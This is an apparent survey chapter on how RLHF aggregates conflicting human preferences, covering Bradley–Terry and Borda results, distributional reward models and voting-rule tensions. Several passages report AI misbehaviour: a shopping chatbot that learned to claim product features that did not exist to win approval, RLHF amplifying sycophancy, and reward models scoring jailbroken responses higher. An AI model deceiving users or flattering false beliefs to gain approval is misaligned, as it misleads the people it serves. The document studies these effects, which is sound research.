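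In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and response were identical each time. The researchers classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator rated the same stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. In four of the seven PluriHarms prompt pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so the remaining three pairs give a cleaner test. On those three, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated two requests for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

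The less consistent annotators also gave systematically different ratings from the more consistent ones. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering shifts mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. But that figure, 13.19, is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by roughly half as much.

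It isn't clear that the remaining annotators are closer to the truth. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent because their ratings have little room to differ, and this could explain part of the link between consistency and harsher ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models. They argue that the inconsistencies aren't just carelessness, since they persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. They suggest repeating some items, with the same and with different wording, before treating the answers as preferences.

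People can be vague even about comparisons, which may be easier to answer than ratings. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot responses and explain their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected response as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many justified the response they had rejected. This suggests that a written justification is weak evidence of a firm preference. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference data is wrong, because a real platform records the original choice.

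### Judgments made before the outcome

Even a firm and consistent choice can be bad for the person who makes it. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, uses the term "inversion problem" for the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour. Someone may eat crisps whenever there are some in the cupboard and still wish it held something healthier. Doctors' prescribing changes over the day as they tire, and a model fitted to their decisions would learn the effects of fatigue along with their medical judgement. This gap between choices and preferences matters even to a developer who only wants to give one person what they want. A later section considers whether preferences are the right target at all.

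Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a case where the AI system helps create this gap. Their chatbot advised shoppers who each needed a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see the products' features. A shopper's utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the needed feature. For buying a product with the feature, it was the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid.

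When the researchers trained the chatbot on judgments made straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. A chatbot can get a good immediate judgment by making the outcome sound better than it will be. To address this, the researchers had a language model simulate the purchase and its result, and collected the judgment only afterwards. The simulated outcome depends on the product itself, so a false claim is more likely to lead to a bad purchase and a poor judgment.

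The researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 people:

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | Utility | Share who regretted buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgments | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Judgments after simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before learning the outcome, so immediate ratings would have given a developer no reason to prefer the better one. But a language model supplied all the training judgments, and people only tested the resulting chatbots. The outcome is also easy to simulate and check when someone is shopping for a specified feature, unlike when they want advice about a career or a marriage.

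### How policy training enlarges a small bias

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, shows how much a slight bias can grow. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the formula for the trained policy, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/λ). Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the reference policy's responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/λ) over the agreeing responses and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. Then

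odds of agreeing after training = odds before × m₁/m₀

Training therefore increases agreement exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Suppose annotators prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one 60% of the time, and responses within each group are equally good. The fitted rewards then differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference policy agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, the trained policy agrees 27% of the time with λ = 1 and 94% of the time with λ = 0.1.

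When responses within a group differ, the strength of annotators' preferences matters as well as the direction. With a large λ, training increases agreement if agreeing responses have the higher average reward. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, they do when the log-odds of choosing the agreeing response, averaged over all pairings of an agreeing response with a correcting one, are positive. Suppose the agreeing response is chosen 55% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are then −0.11, so correcting responses have the higher average reward even though annotators favour the agreeing response in most pairings. With a small λ, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can dominate m₁ and reverse the result.

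To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then sampled several new responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more responses made the chosen one more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This supports the account that optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward. The experiment didn't trace the bias to particular annotators, so that link rests on the theory.

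Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is λ · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the example, this penalty equals the reward gap of 0.41 and brings agreement back to 20%. The resulting policy is the closest to the one training would otherwise have produced, among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy. They derived this correction but didn't test it in a full training run. It requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The correction also leaves in place any sycophancy the reference policy already had.

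### When a misspecified model still ranks correctly

A wrong choice model can still give a useful reward. Sun and colleagues argue that picking the best of several candidates requires only the right order. Some of the errors above change the gaps between scores but not their order. These include using the wrong noise curve, misjudging choice sharpness, and loss aversion around a fixed reference point. The best response therefore keeps the top score, though the changed gaps can still distort a policy trained with a drift penalty.

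If a person is biased towards some feature of a response, the fitted reward can rank a worse response above a better one. This happens whenever the bias favours the worse response by more than the difference in quality, so as the bias grows, the pairs closest in quality are misranked first.

The harm from such a bias depends on whether it conflicts with quality. Suppose quality varies across responses with a standard deviation of 1, and an unrelated bias, say towards a formal tone, varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, both normally distributed. The biased reward ranks 91% of pairs correctly. The best of 500 responses by this reward averages 2.91 standard deviations above mean quality, compared with 3.04 under a perfect reward. The loss is small, although the chosen responses are noticeably more formal than average. In the shopping experiment, by contrast, the false claims that won approval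 also led people to buy the wrong product, and harder optimisation made the outcome worse.

Reward models are usually checked by their accuracy on held-out comparisons, which won't reveal such a bias if the same annotators supplied the test labels. Accuracy is also not very sensitive to random errors in the training labels. When Wu flipped 10% of them at random, it fell by only 0.9 percentage points. In the smaller of two reward models, flipping about 16% was enough to halve the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses.

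Modelling the bias explicitly helps only if the developer has identified the right one. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), a learner that treated every person as merely noisy did far worse than one that knew the form of their irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they can't see a large one further off. A learner that assumes they saw both will conclude that the two rewards are worth about the same.

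Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small bias constructed to do harm can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so better models of human choice lead to better rewards.

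## What a single reward learns from people who disagree

People can judge carefully and consistently and still prefer different answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgments in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where several people had judged each pair of responses. Annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting disagreements where no one had more than a slight preference.

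The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why people disagreed. Length was the most common reason, contributing to 38% of the disputes in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed things to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Errors in a response contributed to only 14% and 24% of the disputes, respectively.

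When people disagree, a reward model still has to give each response one score, and what that score measures depends on how the fitting procedure combines their choices.

### The Borda result

Suppose annotators compare a fixed set of responses to one prompt, and let P(y, z) be the share of choices between y and z that favour y. If the developer has unlimited comparisons, annotators compare every pair equally often, and each response can have any score, then the Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled data ranks the responses by Borda count. The Borda count of y is the average of P(y, z) over all other responses z.

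To prove this, let B(y) be the average of P(y, z) over all responses z. Include y itself, and count that comparison as a tie, so P(y, y) = 1/2. This doesn't change the ranking, but it shortens the proof. When the loss is at its minimum, every response's predicted wins equal its observed wins, as an earlier section showed. In terms of averages, that means

B(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

Now define

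f(t) = average over z of σ(t − r(z))

This is the win rate the model predicts for a response with score t. The function is the same for every response, and it rises with t because σ does. Since B(y) = f(r(y)), one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when its fitted reward is higher.

Regularisation doesn't affect the ranking, because it adds a positive multiple of r(y) to the right-hand side, which therefore still rises with r(y). The proof doesn't require the choices to follow the Bradley–Terry model, so it holds for any mixture of people, however much they disagree.

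The match between fitted scores and Borda scores depends on the logistic curve. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) includes a 1963 derivation by Bühlmann and Huber that starts from the requirement that total wins carry all the information about the scores. That requirement leads to the Bradley–Terry model. Thurstone's model does not meet it, so two responses with equal Borda scores can get different scores from a Thurstone fit.

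The mathematics comes from sport. In 1929 Ernst Zermelo used maximum likelihood to rate the players in the 1924 New York chess tournament, as *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026) recounts. When all players meet equally often, the fitted ratings rank them by games won, which *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes as a familiar result. Halpern and colleagues say that Zermelo and several later writers assumed a Bradley–Terry model had generated the results, and credit Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, with the version closest to the theorem above. *Distributional Preference Learning* applied it to RLHF.

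### The five colour voters

In the earlier example, two voters rank red over green over blue and three rank blue over red over green, which gives Borda scores of 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green. The Bradley–Terry fit to these choices puts red about 0.31 above blue and blue about 1.24 above green.

| Pair | Voters who prefer the first colour | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
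| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |

The model's prediction for every pair is off by about 18 percentage points, but its totals are right. For red, 58% and 82% add up to 1.4 wins per voter, or 7 wins across the five voters.

No set of scores could match all three rows. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of red over green must equal the odds of red over blue times the odds of blue over green. Those are 2 to 3 and 3 to 2, so red and green would be evenly matched, but all five voters prefer red.

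Policy training then uses the wrong ranking. If the reference policy gives the three colours equal probability and λ = 1, the trained policy answers red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. With λ = 0.1, it answers red 95% of the time, although three of the five voters prefer blue to red. DPO would do the same because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, removing the reward model doesn't settle whose preferences count.

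### Broad acceptability or majority support

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner, here red, as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and note that the rule ranks polarising responses lower. That has some appeal when a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, since blue would leave two people in five with the answer they like least.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues devised this example in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). They think the model should answer blue because it is the majority's first choice and the Condorcet winner. Critics of the Borda count also complain that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. In a chatbot, this could mean careful, hedged answers that few people would either object to or choose.

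Which colour serves the group better depends on how much the three blue voters like red. If each voter's first choice has a utility of 1, their last choice has a utility of 0, and red has a utility of s to each blue voter, then red's total utility is 2 + 3s and blue's is 3. Red is better for the group if s is above 1/3, and blue is better if s is below 1/3. The Borda count in effect assumes that s is 1/2, because red is halfway down the blue voters' rankings. The comparisons are the same whatever s is, so they can't show whether this assumption is right.

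Green changes the winner even though it comes last. With only red and blue to choose from, blue would win by 60% to 40%. Adding green shows that two voters rank blue below even green, while the other three rank red second. This is some evidence of how strongly people feel if green is a serious answer, and much weaker evidence if green is a poor answer that happened to be in the sample, but the Borda count gives it the same weight in both cases.

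### Hidden context

The theorem applies to hidden context of any kind, meaning any unrecorded influence on a choice, and not only to disagreement between people. *Distributional Preference Learning* lists several forms:

- The annotator's identity is hidden if the developer pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them.
- The instructions are hidden if some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, and the developer combined the two sets.
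- Circumstances such as the day of the week may influence the annotator without appearing in the data.
- A passing error of judgment, as in Thurstone's model, is also hidden.

In each case the fitted reward averages over whatever is hidden, and it does so by Borda count.

The paper illustrates this with a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find more helpful, including some about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the grant to afford college.

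Suppose 80% of customers prefer the answer without the grant. With only two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote, and the answer without the grant scores log 4, or about 1.39, higher. If the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability, the trained policy mentions the grant 20% of the time with λ = 1 and about once in a million answers with λ = 0.1.

Suppose reading about the grant lowers a high-income student's utility by 1 unit and raises a low-income student's by 20. Mentioning it then raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. The developer could avoid the conflict by including the student's income in the prompt, since the model could then learn a different answer for each group. But the developer would have to know that income matters and be able to ask about it.

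### Borda count and average utility

*Distributional Preference Learning* gives a formula for the difference between these two ways of combining preferences. Let uᵢ(y) be the utility of response y to person i. Let Fᵢ be the function that converts this utility into a percentile: the share of all responses that person i values less, with ties counting half. Then

average utility of y = average over people of uᵢ(y)

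Borda score of y = average over people of Fᵢ(uᵢ(y))

The answer about the grant may be far better for a low-income student than every alternative, but its percentile can't go above 100%. If most responses are close to average for a person, a difference in utility near the middle changes a response's percentile a lot, while the same difference at the extremes changes it very little. The Borda count therefore gives less weight to very strong likes and dislikes than average utility does.

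This isn't always a fault, because percentiles put everyone on the same scale. Averaging gives the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences, which the paper warns could be dangerous.

Except for some unusual distributions, the two methods produce the same ranking if individual departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. This condition would hold if people differed only by random noise of a constant size. It fails when some responses are more divisive than others.

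Even majority support for the response with the higher average doesn't guarantee agreement. Suppose 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. B is valued at 3 by 90% of people, including everyone who likes A, and at 1 by the others. Everyone values C at 2.

| Response | Average utility | Majority results | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | Beats B and C, each by 60% to 40% | 60% |
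| B | 2.8 | Beats C by 90% to 10% | 65% |
| C | 2.0 | Loses to both | 25% |

A has more than twice B's average utility and beats both B and C in a majority vote. The fitted reward still ranks B first, because B's large win over C counts for more than its narrow loss to A.

A better method of fitting the comparisons wouldn't solve this. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the other half. B is then better than A by 1 on average. If B were instead worth 1 and −3 to the two halves, it would be worse than A by 1 on average. People split evenly between A and B in both cases, so no method can distinguish the cases using only the comparisons.

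Ratings could distinguish them if people reported their utilities on a common scale, because a least-squares fit converges on each response's average rating. But people may use the scale differently, and those who give extreme ratings to everything they aren't indifferent to will get extra weight.

Developers can also apply other rules to the pooled comparisons, such as counting majority victories, because the shares P(y, z) show which option wins each pair. But they can't count first choices, because different first-place counts can produce the same pooled comparisons. Suppose one voter ranks B over A over C and another ranks C over A over B. Every pair is tied. If the rankings were A over B over C and C over B over A, every pair would still be tied, but A would have a first-place vote and B would have none. The paper proves that, among rules that give points for each position in a ranking,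 only the Borda count and its rescalings can be computed from pooled comparisons.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Distributional preference learning (DPL), the method the paper is named after, is meant to help developers detect hidden context. It replaces each response's single score with a distribution of scores. The distribution should be narrow for a response that everyone values about equally and wide for one that divides people. Its width represents disagreement in the choices rather than a shortage of data, so it needn't shrink with more comparisons.

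One version assumes that the distribution is normal. A network gives each response a mean m(y) and a standard deviation s(y), and

P(A over B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

This is Thurstone's model with a separate noise level for each response. In the other version, called categorical, the network assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. The chance of choosing A over B is the chance that a score drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B, plus half the chance of a tie. Both versions learn by maximising the probability of the recorded choices.

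To measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

explained variance = Var(m) / (Var(m) + average of s²)

Here Var(m) is the variance of the mean scores across responses. A value of 1 means that the responses account for all the variation in scores. Lower values mean that more of it comes from hidden context.

The first test of DPL used simulated choices. Each option was a number a between 0 and 1. Its utility was a below 0.8 and, depending on a hidden coin flip, either 2a or 0 from 0.8 upwards, so the average utility was a throughout. The Borda score is a + 0.1 below 0.8, then drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8, because the high options lose to nearly every other option half the time. Ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda score, including the drop. DPL correctly gave the options above 0.8 a much wider distribution.

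### Mixing helpfulness with harmlessness

The main experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in one half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, without labeling which instruction applied to each comparison.

At first the combined models could often infer which instruction the annotators had followed from the prompt alone, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. So the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite instruction. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original annotators 63% of the time when it judged by the same instruction they had used.

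Explained variance fell when the two instructions were mixed. In the version with normal distributions, it was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for both. In the categorical version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop was visible in both versions, but no fixed threshold signals a problem, because 0.53 was the value for mixed data in the normal version and for harmlessness alone in the categorical version.

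The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They used 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one jailbroken, to the same prompt. A reward model that scores the jailbroken response higher would presumably train a chatbot to give it. For ordinary requests, they also checked how often each model gave the higher score to the response that human annotators judged more helpful.

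For DPL, they compared two ways of turning a distribution into a score. One uses the mean. The other, which they call risk-averse, uses the 0.01 quantile, the value below which 1% of the distribution falls.

| Training data | Model and score | Preferred the jailbroken response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Ordinary | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | Ordinary | 3.7% | 49.5% |
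| Both | Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Normal DPL, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Normal DPL, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Categorical DPL, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Categorical DPL, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Jailbroken responses tend to be more helpful in the narrow sense that they do what the user asked, which is why the helpfulness model scored more than half of them above the safe response. The harmlessness model scored nearly all of them below it, but was no better than chance at predicting which response was more helpful. The model trained on the pooled data fell between the two, and still scored the harmful response higher a quarter of the time.

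DPL scored by its mean did slightly worse than the ordinary model, so the improvement came from risk-averse scoring. One prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. DPL gave the jailbroken article a higher mean than the refusal but also a wider distribution, so the article had a lower 0.01 quantile. For instance, a response with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 has a 0.01 quantile of about −1.3, so it would score lower than one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3, whose quantile is about −0.2.

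This is good evidence that DPL can find a conflict between two instructions, and that avoiding divisive responses can make a reward model safer. It is weaker evidence about disagreement between people, because the researchers created much of the conflict by relabelling. The difference in the best result is also small: the model preferred 25 jailbroken responses instead of 47. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on them.

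### Interpreting a wide distribution

A wide distribution shows that people's choices about a response conflict, but not why. Annotators may have lasting differences, or each may be unsure. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) also raises the possibility that forced choices hide ties. If nobody prefers either of two responses but everyone has to choose, the result can look the same as an even split between people with firm, opposite preferences.

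DPL can also assign the disagreement to the wrong response, because comparing two responses shows only the combined spread of their scores. For the 80–20 split over the Pell Grant, one fit gives the answer that mentions the grant a fixed score of 0, and the answer without it a mean of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 1. Another fit gives the answer without the grant a fixed score of 0, and the one that mentions it a mean of −0.84 and a standard deviation of 1. Both predict that 80% of people will prefer the answer without the grant, but risk-averse scoring picks the answer that mentions it under the first fit and the answer without it under the second. Comparisons with other responses can help locate the disagreement, as they did in the simulation, but until they do, risk-averse scoring could as easily hurt the low-income students as protect them.

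Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on real disagreements between annotators. A standard model trained on HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness ratings scored two responses almost as far apart when annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions as when they agreed on the better one. The average gap was 1.34 points when they disagreed and 1.57 when they agreed. Bradley–Terry models had the same problem, even when the training data included every annotator's choice separately.

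Under the Borda theorem, two responses that split people evenly, with no other comparisons, would get equal scores. A real network may score them differently because it also generalises from other prompts. If annotators usually prefer detailed answers, for example, it may give the longer response a much higher score even on a question where they are divided.

Zhang and colleagues then trained their own distributional reward models on all the individual judgments. These models were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen disputed pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike the jailbreak experiment, this test used disagreements that arose naturally between people.

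Even an accurate distribution for each response doesn't show which annotators like which response. Suppose two answers each please half of the annotators. DPL gives them the same distribution whether they please the same half or opposite halves. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, accept that the overlap doesn't matter when a model is choosing a single reply. Over a series of decisions, though, it determines whether the model can please different people in turn or disappoints the same people every time. They instead fit a set of complete reward functions, each of which can represent one group's preferences across all responses. On the same jailbreak test, averaging these functions' scores favored the jailbroken response 17.6% of the time, without any risk-averse scoring.

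## How data collection and model limits change the aggregation rule

A Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count when annotators compare every pair equally often, the developer keeps every vote, and the model can give each response any score. Few training runs meet all three conditions. If any one fails, a different response can rank first, even if nobody's preferences change.

### Which responses annotators compare

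A response's Borda score depends on which other responses are in the sample. Halpern and colleagues therefore define it as the chance that the response beats one drawn at random from the same source.

In the five-person example, red beats green in 100% of comparisons, and blue beats green in 60%. Against red and blue responses, blue's win rate is 10 percentage points higher than red's, counting a response's comparison with itself as a tie. If green makes up a share g of the sampled responses, red comes first only when 0.4g > 0.1(1 − g), that is, when g is above 20%. A model that rarely answers green would therefore produce a reward that favours blue.

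Near-copies have a similar effect. Suppose the sample also includes a misspelled version of blue, and everyone ranks it just below the correct spelling.

| Response | Wins without the copy | Wins with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 9 |
| Blue | 6 | 11 |
| Blue, misspelled | – | 6 |
| Green | 2 | 4 |

Blue now comes first because it gains five wins over its own copy, while red gains only two wins over that copy. If people were indifferent between the two spellings, red would still lead by 9 to 8.5. Blue would need three such copies to lead, by 13.5 to 13.

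Language models often produce near-copies because they can phrase the same answer in many ways. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines when a reward-fitting method is robust to them. For any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that if a new response is within ε of an existing one, the two get rewards within δ of each other, and adding the new response changes no existing response's reward by more than δ. The definition assumes enough data to know the true vote shares, and the regularised Bradley–Terry fit doesn't meet it.

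Their solution gives each response y a weight w(y), which is the share of the whole space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other response in the sample. The loss becomes

−Σ w(y) · w(z) · P(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (μ/2) · Σ w(y) · r(y)²

where P(y, z) is the share of people who prefer y to z, the first sum covers all ordered pairs, and μ sets the strength of regularisation. The fitted rewards then rank responses by a weighted win rate, in which beating a response from a crowded region counts for less.

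For example, suppose the possible responses fill a square with sides of length 1, and the sample contains the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last corner at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The last corner and its near-copy share the remaining 0.42, and their combined weight approaches 0.375 as the near-copy moves closer to the corner.

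Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust if people's rewards change gradually with distance. In the colour example, it keeps red first however many copies of blue there are, provided people are indifferent between the copies and the copies share blue's original weight of one third. It can fail with the misspelling. If the two spellings split that weight equally, the method puts blue first, with a weighted win rate of 65% to red's 63%. The assumption of gradual change doesn't hold here, because everyone strongly prefers one spelling to the other even though the two responses are almost the same.

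The researchers also tested the method on descriptions of Paris, with a language model simulating three types of annotator. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art with the ordinary loss, but barely changed the average rewards with the weighted loss. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem and say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

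The weights also depend on how the developer measures distance. A measure based on wording might treat "this mushroom is safe to eat" and "this mushroom is not safe to eat" as nearly identical. Halpern and colleagues conclude that, with this method, the developer must decide when two responses count as close instead of finding duplicates.

Leaving some pairs out of the comparisons can affect the fitted ranking as much as adding responses. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) illustrates this with a Condorcet cycle like the earlier one, in which majorities of two thirds prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If annotators never compare A with C, the fitted reward ranks A first and predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, although only a third do. If they never compare A with B instead, B ranks first.

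### Vote shares or majority labels

When several people judge the same pair, the developer can keep all their votes or only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems keep only the majority's choice, which turns every vote share into 0 or 1. The proof of the Borda result still works, but a response's average win rate now measures how many majority contests it wins. Ranking responses this way is called the Copeland rule.

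In the colour example, blue wins two majority contests, red wins one and green wins none, so majority labels put blue first. A Condorcet winner always comes first under this rule because it wins every contest. In the earlier 23-voter cycle, each option wins one contest, so all three get the same score even though some majorities were much narrower than others.

Majority labels hide the size of the minority in the same way. In the earlier Pell Grant example, an 80–20 split would look unanimous, and only regularisation would limit the score gap between the two answers.

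Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, use the Copeland rule to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite violating several standard voting requirements. They assume that exactly one person labels each pair, since a second label would double the cost. Each recorded preference share is then 0 or 1, and they prove that the fitted reward ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one.

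The theorem is correct, but it defines the Condorcet winner by the recorded labels. When each pair has only one label, the "majority" for that pair is the one annotator who happened to judge it. Suppose a large population is divided in the same way as the five colour voters, and the developer draws annotators at random.

| Who labels the three pairs | Blue first | Red first | Three-way tie |
|---|---|---|---|
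| A different person for each pair | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| One person for all three pairs | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A majority of three new people for each pair | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| A majority of the whole population | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When a different person labels each pair, the population's Condorcet winner comes first less often than red does. Red and green can also tie, even though everyone prefers red to green. This happens when the labels form a cycle in which blue beats red, red beats green and green beats blue. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that unanimity can fail in this way.

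In one OpenAI procedure, annotators received four to nine responses to rank. If one person ranks the whole set, the Condorcet winner is that person's favourite.

With one label per pair, red wins 1.4 comparisons on average, blue 1.2 and green 0.4, which is the Borda order. A network trained on many versions of the same question, each labelled by a different person, should therefore still learn something close to the Borda ranking, though the single labels add noise.

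Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental" and recommend using majority labels when several people judge each pair. But when the population is split 60–40, it takes about 65 annotators per pair to identify the majority correctly 95% of the time. Majority labels also conflict with another of the paper's aims, that a model should give two answers in proportion to their support. Once the developer has discarded the vote shares, the reward model can't distinguish a 60–40 split from a 90–10 one.

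### Limited reward models can overrule everyone

When each response has its own free score and annotators compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit respects unanimity. If everyone prefers A to B, anyone who ranks B above a third response also ranks A above it, so A has the higher Borda score and therefore the higher fitted score. This guarantee can fail when the reward model computes scores from a response's features.

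Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study rewards that are a weighted sum of features, as in a reward model that keeps a language model's internal representation fixed and trains only a final layer. They prove that such a model can score B above A when everyone prefers A, even if the developer has each person's complete ranking. The result holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and many other convex losses, including the hinge loss.

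We can picture each response as a point and the feature weights as an arrow from the origin. A response's score depends on how far it lies in the arrow's direction, and training sets the arrow. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* what can go wrong with just one annotator and an arrow of fixed length. In the version of their example below, the annotator cares twice as much about accuracy as about detail.

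| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Annotator's utility | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator prefers C to B, but the fitted reward ranks B higher. A differs from the other two mainly in detail, so pointing the arrow towards detail makes the model much more confident about the two comparisons involving A. B and C are close together, so getting their order wrong raises the loss only slightly. The best arrow of length 1 has a weight of 0.998 on detail and 0.055 on accuracy. Its total loss is 1.34, compared with 1.68 for an arrow of the same length in the annotator's true direction.

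A longer arrow in the true direction would fit all three comparisons well, but disagreement among several annotators can keep the arrow short. If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% prefer the other, a model with a large score gap assigns almost no probability to the 40%'s choice, which raises the loss.

In Ge and colleagues' proof, two groups rank three responses in opposite orders, and each response has a near-copy. The groups agree on only one pair, in which both prefer the copy of the third response to the original. The disputed comparisons determine the arrow's direction, and the original gets a higher score than the copy.

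Ge and colleagues prove that, with linear rewards, fitting to majority labels recovers a ranking that agrees with every majority if the model can represent one. But every rule that uses only the direction of each majority, including this one, can still violate unanimity.

"Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" proposes a procedure called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that can be ranked first under those limits, it picks the one that beats the most others by majority, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. A computer can do this efficiently by solving a series of small linear programs. The developer only needs to know which preferences are unanimous and which response the majority prefers in each pair, and could estimate both from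 a sample. However, the procedure replaces the usual training loss, and the paper doesn't test it on a language model.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that the problem persists when the reward model is a more flexible function, either a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if its parameters are suitably bounded. For polynomials of degree d, their example needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses, so 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They position the disputed responses so that only one polynomial of that degree gives those responses their best scores. They then add a near-copy of one response. Everyone prefers the copy to the original, but that polynomial gives the copy a lower score. They conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

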